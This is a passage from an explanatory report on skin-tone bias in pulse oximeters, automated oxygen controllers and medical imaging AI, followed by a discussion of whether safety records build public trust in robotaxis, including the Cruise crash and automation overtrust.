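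Researchers at the University of Michigan drew wide attention to the problem in 2020. They searched hospital records for patients whose oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96% within ten minutes of an arterial blood test. In their own hospital, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these tests for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In records from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors use the term occult hypoxemia for dangerously low blood oxygen that the oximeter shows as normal. According to Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025), this analysis led to more research in two years than the previous two decades had produced.

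The records left several things uncertain. They gave each patient's race but not their skin tone, and a patient's oxygen level can change a lot in ten minutes. The comparison also depends on how often patients in each group have low oxygen. If low oxygen were more common among Black patients, a larger share of those with a reading of 94% would have it, even if the oximeter were equally accurate for everyone.

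*Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) reports a laboratory study of 146 healthy volunteers, 25 with light skin, 78 with medium skin and 43 with dark skin. The study lowered their oxygen under controlled conditions and compared readings from two widely used hospital oximeters with arterial blood measurements. When blood flow in the finger was low, the oximeters showed 92% to 96% despite a true saturation below 88% in 1.1% of cases for light skin, 8.2% for medium skin and 21.1% for dark skin. On light skin, only low blood flow was linked to readings that were too high. On medium and dark skin, the error also grew as oxygen fell. Very ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, so the patients who most need monitoring may get the largest errors.

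EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco, found a different overall pattern. Research staff at the bedside recorded oximeter readings at the moment of each blood test, 1,760 times in all, and measured skin colour with an instrument. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the median reading was 1.7 points too low and that only 20% of readings were too high. After adjustment, the difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points.

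Readings that are too low are usually the safer error because they prompt staff to give oxygen sooner. Dark-skinned patients had less of this protection, and more of their readings were too high. Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, called a reading that is too high the "worrisome direction" in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025). According to Healio, she also suggested that the differences would probably be larger at low saturations. The median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, so most of its measurements provide little evidence about patients who are short of oxygen.

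### A small shift with a large effect

The largest of these bedside studies, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home. The researchers collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive-care units and deliberately recruited many people with darker skin. All five models read too low when true saturation was high and too high when it was low, which helps explain how oximeters can usually read too low and still miss low oxygen. At any given saturation, readings for a typical dark-skinned patient were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for a typical light-skinned one.

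A higher reading therefore makes an oximeter more accurate on dark skin at high saturations and less accurate at low ones. The EquiOx data came mostly from high saturations, while the Michigan researchers counted only overly high readings at low ones, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

Even a difference of 1.5 points matters near a threshold. The health service told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Suppose that patients with a true saturation of 92% get readings that average 92% on light skin and 93.5% on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. About 16% of the readings on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin will be above 94%.

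Martin and colleagues found that when patients' true saturation was 92% or less, oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark-skinned patients and 1.2% to 26.9% for light-skinned patients, depending on the model. The choice of model mattered so much that a dark-skinned patient with the best model for dark skin was less likely to get a falsely reassuring reading than a light-skinned patient with the worst model for light skin.

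Dark-skinned patients also had fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say oximeters work worse on dark skin. This is correct for total errors, but the two kinds of error have very different consequences. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary hospital trip or unneeded oxygen, while a missed case can delay life-saving treatment.

The standard measure of oximeter accuracy, A_rms, doesn't show whether readings tend to be too high or too low, because it is the square root of the mean squared error. An oximeter that reads 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 points too high on dark skin, with a random error of 3 points on both, would have an A_rms of about 3.1 for each group. Even reporting A_rms separately by skin tone would not reveal the difference.

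An important weakness of the study as evidence about home use is that its patients were critically ill and on ventilators. Poor circulation may have made the differences larger than they would be in people at home. Only 3% of the blood tests showed a saturation below 88%, so the study's estimates of occult hypoxemia are imprecise.

### Why other studies find no difference

The evidence is more mixed than the larger studies suggest. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. But the largest of the nine, with 400 patients, included only one person with dark skin, so it could compare only light and medium skin.

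More recent contrary findings are harder to dismiss. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on patients in Brazil and found large random errors but no evidence of bias by skin tone. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (2024) covers 579 patients and 4,030 pairs of measurements, and reports no clinically significant difference by skin colour or between Black and white patients. Its average errors still differed by up to about 0.9 points between grades of skin colour. Martin and colleagues found that differences in that range could greatly increase the number of missed cases, so the 2024 paper and theirs may disagree less about the size of the difference than about whether it matters.

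Some of the reassuring results come from manufacturers. Khanna, Beard and colleagues (2023), several of whom work for GE HealthCare, pooled nine studies of a device made by the company in *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* and found little difference by skin tone. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports Masimo's announcement that its oximeter produced no cases of occult hypoxemia in 50 intensive-care patients. By the rule of three, zero cases in 50 patients rules out only rates above about 6%. These devices may well be better than others, since models differ so much, but 50 patients are too few to show it.

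On balance, there is good evidence that many oximeters read higher on dark skin. The effect is expected from physics, the pig experiment isolated it, and the study with the most measurements, which also assessed skin tone objectively, found it in all five models. How often this leads to a missed case depends on the model, the patient's circulation and how low their oxygen is.

### Why nobody can simply subtract the error

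Some doctors have suggested subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings. Engineers at Washington University in St. Louis tested the idea on the records of 139,000 intensive-care patients. According to WashU's *Bias from pulse oximeters remains even if corrected by race, study finds*, readings varied more for Black and Asian patients than for white patients. No fixed subtraction made the oximeter detect low oxygen as well in Black patients as in white patients.

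Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports a similar problem in 1,024 ventilated patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, Black patients were three times as likely as white patients to have too little oxygen and twice as likely to have too much. Lowering the reading would help patients with too little oxygen but expose those with too much to even more. Race is also a poor stand-in for pigment, since skin colour varies widely among people who identify with the same race.

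### An error that changes a diagnosis

Doctors also use oximeters to diagnose sleep apnea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during sleep. Under a common rule, a shallow-breathing event counts only if oxygen saturation drops by at least 4 percentage points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes an analysis of two large US studies of sleep. Among breathing events that researchers identified from airflow, the share that met the 4-point rule was 21% lower for Black participants than for white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other.

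A measure based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. Among Black participants, it was associated with heart disease or death, while the oxygen-based measures were not. This suggests that the oximeter, or the way doctors score its readings, misses events that affect health.

The pig experiment suggests a possible mechanism. If pigment makes the oximeter less responsive to changes in oxygen, a true drop of 4.2 points might appear as 3.8 and not be counted, even if the absolute readings were only slightly wrong. The sleep researchers could not confirm this because they did not compare the readings with arterial blood.

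*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether switching from the 4-point rule to a looser one, which accepts a 3-point drop or a brief awakening, changes who gets a diagnosis. Its conclusion about race seems to conflict with the evidence of oximeter bias, but an oximeter that understates drops in oxygen could affect the results under both rules. The lack of a racial difference between the rules therefore doesn't show that the oximeter is unbiased.

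### Whether doctors catch the error

A wrong reading harms a patient only if nobody notices it. A doctor can look for other signs of low oxygen or order an arterial blood test, but the test is painful, measures oxygen saturation at only one moment, and is rarely used. Putcha and colleagues cite an emergency-department study of patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had the test.

Doctors do not appear to compensate for oximeter errors. Stanford Health Policy (2026) reports that across 3.5 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2014 and 2018, Black patients received significantly less follow-up care, including less supplemental oxygen, than white patients with the same oximeter readings. If oximeters overestimate Black patients' oxygen, Black patients need more supplemental oxygen on average than white patients with the same reading. The misreading cannot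 by itself explain why patients with identical readings received different care, but the result shows that doctors' decisions made the disparity worse in these hospitals.

*Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites research linking these inaccuracies to more organ dysfunction and deaths. This link does not show how many patients the oximeter itself harmed, because patients whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may also be sicker or receive worse care for other reasons. It is still convincing that the error exposes people to harm, since untreated low oxygen is dangerous.

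### When a controller acts on the reading

A closed-loop oxygen controller takes the doctor or nurse out of each adjustment. Staff choose a target range, the oximeter measures the patient, and the ventilator raises or lowers the share of oxygen in the air it delivers. If the reading equals the true saturation plus an error b, and the controller keeps the reading at a target T, then

true saturation = T − b

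The controller cannot correct the sensor's error b because it receives only the reading. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites overestimates of 2 to 4 points in patients with darker skin. Suppose a patient's sensor reads 3 points too high and the target range is 92% to 96%. The controller will keep the patient's true saturation between 89% and 93%, while the screen shows readings within the target range. With a target range of 88% to 92%, which doctors use for some patients, true saturation would be between 85% and 89%.

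If a sensor misreads a patient's oxygen level, a better automatic controller holds the patient more steadily at the wrong level. Manual control can accidentally protect such a patient, because staff tend to worry more about too little oxygen than too much and so let readings drift upwards. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that readings follow a normal distribution, but the resulting shares of time in the target range are close to those in a real trial.

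| | Manual control | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 95.5% | 94% |
| Standard deviation of readings | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Time with the reading between 92% and 96% | 62% | 95% |
| Time with true saturation below 90%, accurate sensor | Almost none | Almost none |
| Time with true saturation below 90%, sensor 3 points too high | 5% | 16% |

Automatic control gives far better displayed readings, but the misread patient spends three times as long below 90% as under manual control. This result depends on assuming that manual readings drift upwards. If they averaged 94% with the same spread, the misread patient would spend about 25% of the time below 90% under manual control, and automatic control would be better for everyone. The calculation therefore identifies a risk but does not show that automatic control harms misread patients in practice.

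The comparison comes from a trial that Atakul, Ceylan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)*. The 33 children in the trial, whose median age was 17 months, were on ventilators in four Turkish hospitals. Each child had two hours of automatic control and two hours of manual control, in random order. Readings were in the child's target range for a median of 95.7% of the time under automatic control and 65.6% under manual control. The controller also used less oxygen and needed fewer adjustments by staff.

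Children's readings were slightly above the target range for a median of 14.2% of the time under manual control, compared with 0.3% under automatic control. Avoiding this excess benefits a child whose sensor is accurate, because too much oxygen can also do harm, but it removes a margin of safety for a child whose sensor reads too high.

The trial could not have detected such a problem because it measured the controller's performance with the same oximeter that the controller used, so a sensor stuck at 94% would have produced a perfect score.

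The trial also left out the children most likely to be misread. *Closed-loop oxygen control vs. manual oxygen titration* (Tse, 2025), a summary published by the ventilator's maker, Hamilton Medical, lists as a limitation that the trial excluded patients with skin darker than type 4 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The trial paper's discussion confirms that the trial did not include such patients and warns that oximeters can overestimate oxygen on darker skin, but its list of exclusion criteria does not mention skin type. Three of the paper's authors work for Hamilton Medical.

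Tse also describes a trial of a similar controller in 45 adults receiving oxygen through the nose. Readings were in the best range 96.5% of the time under automatic control and 89% under manual control. Readings fell below 88% about equally often under both, so automatic control did not clearly prevent the most dangerous drops.

A hospital could reduce the risk by checking the oximeter against arterial blood before switching the controller on, then raising the target if the oximeter reads too high. If it shows 94% when the true saturation is 91%, raising the target by 3 points would correct the error for the moment. But the error changes with circulation and saturation, so staff would have to repeat the test. A controller could also alert them when blood flow in the finger is low, because the laboratory study found the largest differences by skin tone in those conditions.

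### Software that reads X-rays and retinas

Software that interprets medical images can also miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models labelled a sick patient as having no disease. The models tended to make this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The error was often more common still for people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women. False alarms tended to be less common in these groups, as with oximeters.

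This pattern can have several causes. The models learned from labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and those labels could contain errors. A single cut-off can also produce different miss rates if a disease is more common or more severe in one group. The cause affects how engineers should fix the problem, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears is in the same danger regardless.

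Newer models still have this problem. In 2025 Yang and colleagues tested models trained on images paired with written reports, using five collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The models missed disease more often in women and Black patients than in other patients, and most often in Black women. These gaps were larger than those of qualified radiologists, so the difficulty of the images cannot fully explain them.

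Most chest X-ray software assists a radiologist, who can overrule it, but software can screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one such system, IDx-DR, which photographs the retina in an ordinary clinic and decides whether to refer the patient. In a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

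Results for individual groups could still differ from those averages. Only about 200 participants had the disease. A group that made up a quarter of them would contain about 50 people, so its detection rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The trial was large enough to reveal a severe failure in a group of that size but could easily have missed a moderate one.

The evidence that autonomous screening widens access is stronger. A randomised trial called ACCESS (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) compared autonomous screening with the usual referral to an eye specialist in 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the autonomous test completed it, while only 22% of those referred had an eye examination within six months. Of those the software flagged, 64% went on to see a specialist. Huang and colleagues (2024) compared clinics in the Johns Hopkins health system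 that adopted autonomous screening with clinics that did not. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients who had the recommended eye test rose by about 12 percentage points at the clinics that adopted it and hardly changed at the others.

Better access can outweigh a gap in accuracy. The share of people with the disease who reach a specialist through autonomous screening is

share tested × detection rate × share who follow up

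With the ACCESS figures and a detection rate of 87%, this is 1.00 × 0.87 × 0.64, or about 56%. If the software detected only 70% of cases in some group, the figure for that group would be about 45%, still twice the 22% who saw a specialist under the usual arrangement. A biased system can therefore improve safety even for the group it serves worst. The advantage shrinks where most patients already have regular examinations, and could disappear if people the software wrongly clears stop seeing a specialist.

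The same reasoning applies less well to oximeters. Almost every hospital already has them, so wider access doesn't help the patients they misread, and the relevant alternative is a more accurate oximeter.

### Where the FDA's guidance stands

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how manufacturers should test pulse oximeters. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires measurements from only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. The FDA's draft recommends at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and 20 to 24 pairs of measurements from each. Manufacturers would have to meet a target for A_rms and also show that the bias does not vary too much with skin tone.

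This would deal with the largest gap in the standard, but the proposed limit looks too loose. Martin and colleagues calculate that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points between very light and very dark skin at the saturations they studied. That is at the upper end of the differences they found in the five home oximeters, which led to many more missed cases on dark skin. They suggest that regulators consider stricter limits. A limit on miss rates near the thresholds doctors use would address the danger more directly, but would require many more measurements at low saturations.

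The FDA has not yet finalized its draft guidance on oximeters. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency placed this guidance on its second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which means it will publish the document only if resources permit. Separate guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering applications to sell them and their management after sale, is among the agency's top priorities. It has also been a draft since January 2025.

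Manufacturers have begun to respond. Medtronic announced in 2026 that the FDA had cleared a new processor designed to make its Nellcor oximeters read more consistently across skin tones. Closed-loop controllers would benefit from such improvements without changes to their own software, because the error they pass on to the patient comes from the sensor.

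## Does safety produce trust?

Safety justifies trust in a system, but there is little evidence that it makes people trust the system, because people can rarely observe how safe it is. A patient cannot tell by looking at an oximeter whether it reads too high on their skin, and a passenger cannot tell from a smooth ride how often a robotaxi injures someone. More trust is also not always better, because drivers who supervise a very reliable car can stop expecting to intervene, and some then crash.

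### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as getting into a robotaxi or looking away from the road. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well the system performs.

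Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. Someone who dislikes robotaxis may still take one late at night because no other car is available. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of Waymo declined this year while their interest in using it grew.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People misuse a system they trust too much and miss the benefits of one they trust too little. Good calibration also requires people to trust a better system more than a worse one, and to adjust their trust to each task a system performs. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey of 2,898 US vehicle owners, found that 54% had high trust in self-driving vehicles for jobs such as picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. The car may be equally likely to crash on either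 trip, but a crash with children aboard could do much more harm.

The argument from safety to trust has three premises:

1. People can see that a system has a safe record.
2. Seeing the record raises their trust.
3. More trust is good.

### How much of a safe record people can see

Most Americans know about driverless taxis, but few have ridden in one. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March. About 81% knew that companies offer driverless rides, 7% had taken one, and 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found even fewer riders among 5,119 adults, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one.

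Trust is also low where the cars are common. Kyla Thomas, who directs a University of Southern California survey of Los Angeles County, told LAist that she sees Waymos "everywhere" in her neighbourhood. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, and 9% considered such cars safe from accidents, compared with 27% for private cars. Yet in July Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reported the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

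A Texas poll gives some support to the idea that familiarity increases trust. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of people in Austin consider autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo's crash data to March 2026 cover Austin but neither of the other cities, so Austin's residents have probably seen more driverless cars. They have also had the most news about Waymo cars passing school buses. But the cities differ in many other ways, and Austin may have more people who like new technology.

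Serious harm is too rare for anyone to judge a car's safety from their own experience. At the rates in Waymo's data, human drivers would injure a pedestrian about once in 2.7 million miles, and Waymo's cars do so about once in 37 million. If someone rides 1,000 miles a year for ten years, the chance that their car never injures a pedestrian on those rides is 99.6% at the human rate and 99.97% at Waymo's. Waymo's cars are more than 13 times safer by this measure, but nearly every passenger would have the same experience at either rate.

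News coverage has the opposite problem, because it reports crashes but not the miles driven without them. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year at Waymo's rate would have about 27 crashes that injured pedestrians, or one every two weeks. Human drivers would have about 367 over the same distance. Readers would see 27 stories about these robotaxi crashes and none about the 340 crashes that did not happen. The number of stories would grow with the fleet, even if each car became somewhat safer.

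People mostly cannot see for themselves whether a system has a safe record, so they have to depend on someone else to count the crashes and report them honestly.

### Trust after a crash and after a first ride

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly polls US drivers about fully self-driving cars. The figures come from Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

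| AAA poll | Drivers afraid to ride | Crashes since the poll in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Two fatal crashes, including the one in Tempe |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Several, mostly involving driver assistance |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise's crash in San Francisco |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

The rise of 10 percentage points in early 2018 is too large to be chance if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, as the 2025 one did. The crashes are the obvious explanation, but their effect did not last, and by 2022 fear had fallen well below its earlier level. It then rose by 13 points in a year with no crash as famous as the one in Tempe. Fear fell slightly after Cruise's crash, even though that crash led to weeks of bad publicity. According to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, the share of drivers who said they would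 trust a self-driving car was 9% in both early 2023 and early 2024, and rose to 13% in 2025.

These polls can't isolate the effect of a crash because they survey different people each time and everyone is exposed to the same news. Experiments can isolate the effect of seeing errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Forecasting differs greatly from driving, but the result casts doubt on the premise that seeing a good record raises trust, since a good record still contains errors and people may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's.

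People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about the technology than people who haven't. Pew Research Center found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. JD Power (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of the general public.

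But people choose whether to ride, and that alone could explain the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Suppose that riding changes nobody's mind. Of 1,000 adults, 70 are already very comfortable with driverless cars, and 20 of those 70 ride in one. Of the other 930, 30 do. Then 40% of riders and about 5% of non-riders are very comfortable, which matches Pew Research Center's result. Some self-selection is likely, because Batur and Pendyala found that people with graduate degrees are both more comfortable with driverless cars and much more likely to have ridden in one.

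A 2023 JD Power survey asked riders whether their trust had changed. According to ITS Digest, 47% said they gained trust during a ride and 51% said their trust was already high and stayed there. This is better evidence that a ride increases trust, though it relies on enthusiasts' memories of their own feelings. A stronger test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and then measure trust in both halves.

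Riders learn that an autonomous car brakes smoothly and waits at red lights, but they learn little about its safety record. Almost none of them experience a serious failure, so a ride could raise trust by the same amount in a car that was five times as dangerous.

Telling people that self-driving cars are safe seems to do little to build trust. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 US consumers in March 2026, and 53% said they would not ride in a robotaxi. techyes reported that assurances about safety did not change the answers much. JD Power found that the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, but its confidence index stayed at 39 out of 100. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that Londoners are mostly uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe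 they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

### Whether Cruise lost its permit over the crash or the silence

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but ran her over. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. Cruise said the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane.

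Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators, and released the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met the DMV that day and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. A poor internet connection may have frozen or blanked the picture at the crucial moment. Nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging, because they planned to let the "video speak for itself". The DMV later heard about it from another agency, received the full video on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

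California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the performance of the cars and the misrepresentation of safety information as separate grounds for the suspension, along with two broader ones about risk to the public. The initial collision alone did not lead to the suspension, since the DMV let Cruise keep its permits while it believed that the car had simply stopped. But the DMV learned about the dragging and Cruise's silence at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the decision.

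The conditions for getting the permits back suggest that the car's behaviour mattered at least as much. Of the DMV's eight requests, five concerned the causes of the crash and the safety of Cruise's cars and procedures. Two were about why Cruise had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed since, and one was for everything Cruise had given NHTSA. Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's "main concern" was that the car had failed to distinguish a person from another object underneath it.

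Quinn Emanuel put more weight on disclosure and called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". But it was assigned to examine Cruise's communications, not the safety of its cars, and it interviewed no regulators. Cruise would probably have faced some restriction even if it had described the dragging at once. Its silence made a full and immediate suspension much easier to justify, because the DMV could no longer rely on the company's account of its faults.

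The criminal case that followed was entirely about disclosure. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise's written report to NHTSA the day after the crash left out the dragging, and another report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators, but Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede or influence the investigation.

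Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticised Cruise over its internal memo on children, thinks the company's worst fault was misleading reporters and therefore the public. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, he also objects to talk of "rebuilding" trust, since "there is a difference between being trusted and being trustworthy". He thinks Cruise should have been asking how to earn trust in the first place.

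The regulator's opinion seems to have mattered more than the public's. The AAA polls hardly moved, but Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). A regulator can study crash data that passengers never see, so it can calibrate its trust far better than they can, provided companies report the worst parts of a crash.

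### When people trust a system too much

The premise that more trust is good fails when people already trust a system more than it deserves. This is a particular danger when a person has to supervise a system that rarely goes wrong. If a car makes f dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and the driver fails to correct a share s of them, then

crashes per 100,000 miles = f × s

Suppose the car makes 10 such errors and an alert driver fails to correct 2% of them, which causes 0.2 crashes. A software update reduces the errors to 1, but the driver now has so little to do that they fail to correct 30% of errors. Crashes rise by 50%, to 0.3, even though the car is ten times more reliable. Enough further improvement would reverse this, because a car that makes fewer than 0.2 errors is safer than the original even if nobody watches the road. The risk is therefore greatest at intermediate reliability,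 when the driver is no longer alert but the car still makes too many errors to drive unsupervised.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested drivers on a track with a car that steered and braked very reliably but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking straight at it. Neither instructions about the system's limits nor reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel prevented these crashes. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object. All of them had used a highly reliable system, so the result does not show how many would have crashed after using a less reliable one.

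A small field study suggests that this reliance grows with experience. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, observed ten people driving a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The Tempe operator, who looked down a third of the time on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, may have become inattentive in the same way.

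Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the general pattern "calibration debt". People rely on a system more each time it works, and severe failures are too rare to correct that reliance. Their paper is a perspective on AI systems in general and has no new data, but the track experiment fits the pattern well. They recommend "justified trust, not maximal trust".

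People outside the car can also trust it too much, so overtrust remains a problem even when the car has no supervisor. About a quarter of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would cross a road more readily if the approaching car had no human driver, because they trust its programming to stop it. At 40 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example needs about 12 metres to stop, however good its software is. If a better safety record encourages people to step out 8 metres in front of it, some of the safety gain will be lost.

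A population can include both people who trust automated driving too much and people who trust it too little. In the early 2023 AAA survey, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, while 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. A campaign to increase trust in automated driving could reassure the fearful majority but make this minority more dangerous.

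### Whether unequal errors lower trust

A system that makes more errors for some groups than others might lose people's trust even if it is safe on average. The limited evidence suggests that people respond more to overall accuracy and to how a system treats them personally than to differences between groups.

The most useful experiment is a medical one, reported in *Diverse Patients' Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnosis* (2023). Robertson and colleagues asked 2,675 people to imagine needing a diagnosis and to choose between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI. They randomly varied what they told people about the clinic. After weighting to match the US population, 47% chose AI. Telling people that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, which would increase a 47% share to about 57%. Telling them that the clinic avoided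 racial or financial bias had no significant effect.

Trust still differed by group. The odds of choosing AI were 27% lower for Black respondents than for white respondents, but 37% higher for Native Americans. If 47% of white respondents chose AI, about 39% of Black respondents and 55% of Native Americans would too.

This measures a hypothetical choice, which is closer to reliance than to trust. It also tests a promise of fairness, which people may not believe. News that a device has missed disease more often in their own group could have a much larger effect.

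*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), by Wang, Harper and Zhu, measured how fair people thought an algorithm was, not how much they trusted it. People rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of being told it was strongly biased against some groups. An unequal system could therefore keep the trust of the majority it serves well while losing the trust of the people it fails. Those people may stop using it and so stop supplying data about themselves.

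Bias is also a small part of online discussion of medical AI. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts and found that human oversight was the concern in 31.6%, safety in 29.6% and bias in 3.0%. But the posters include many medical staff and are not a sample of patients. People may also say little about bias because they can't observe it. For example, a patient whose oximeter reads too high usually has no way of finding out.

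Groups can trust the same system to different degrees because they face different dangers. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for taxis with drivers. Men rated the two about equally. For many women, the absence of a driver is a safety feature that crash statistics don't measure.

Unequal errors would make trust harder to calibrate even if nobody cared about fairness, because an average error rate can justify everyone's trust only if everyone faces a similar risk. In the earlier example of a driverless car, the dangerous failure rate was 1.27 per 100,000 encounters overall but 10 for children. A parent who relied on the published average would underestimate the danger to their child by a factor of almost eight. Likewise, a doctor who trusts an oximeter reading of 94% to the right degree in a light-skinned patient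 may trust the same reading too much in a dark-skinned one.

### What people need besides safety

A safe system gives people a good reason to trust it, but they also need credible evidence that it is safe. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who worked with JD Power on its survey, calls for transparent performance data and clear accountability, and says companies should expand only where the evidence supports it. The public seems to agree, at least about data. In the Texas poll, 80% to 83% of people in the three cities wanted companies to report all collisions to government agencies, though the poll came from a group that campaigns on the issue.

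Some measures that would increase trust could make a system less safe. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 74% of adults wanted to be able to take control of an autonomous vehicle if something went wrong. A steering wheel might well reassure a robotaxi passenger, but someone who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel could cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Publishing complete crash data, with separate results for children and disabled people, would not create this risk. It might lower trust at first, which would be an improvement wherever people trust the car too much.

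## Does fairness keep a system reliable over time?

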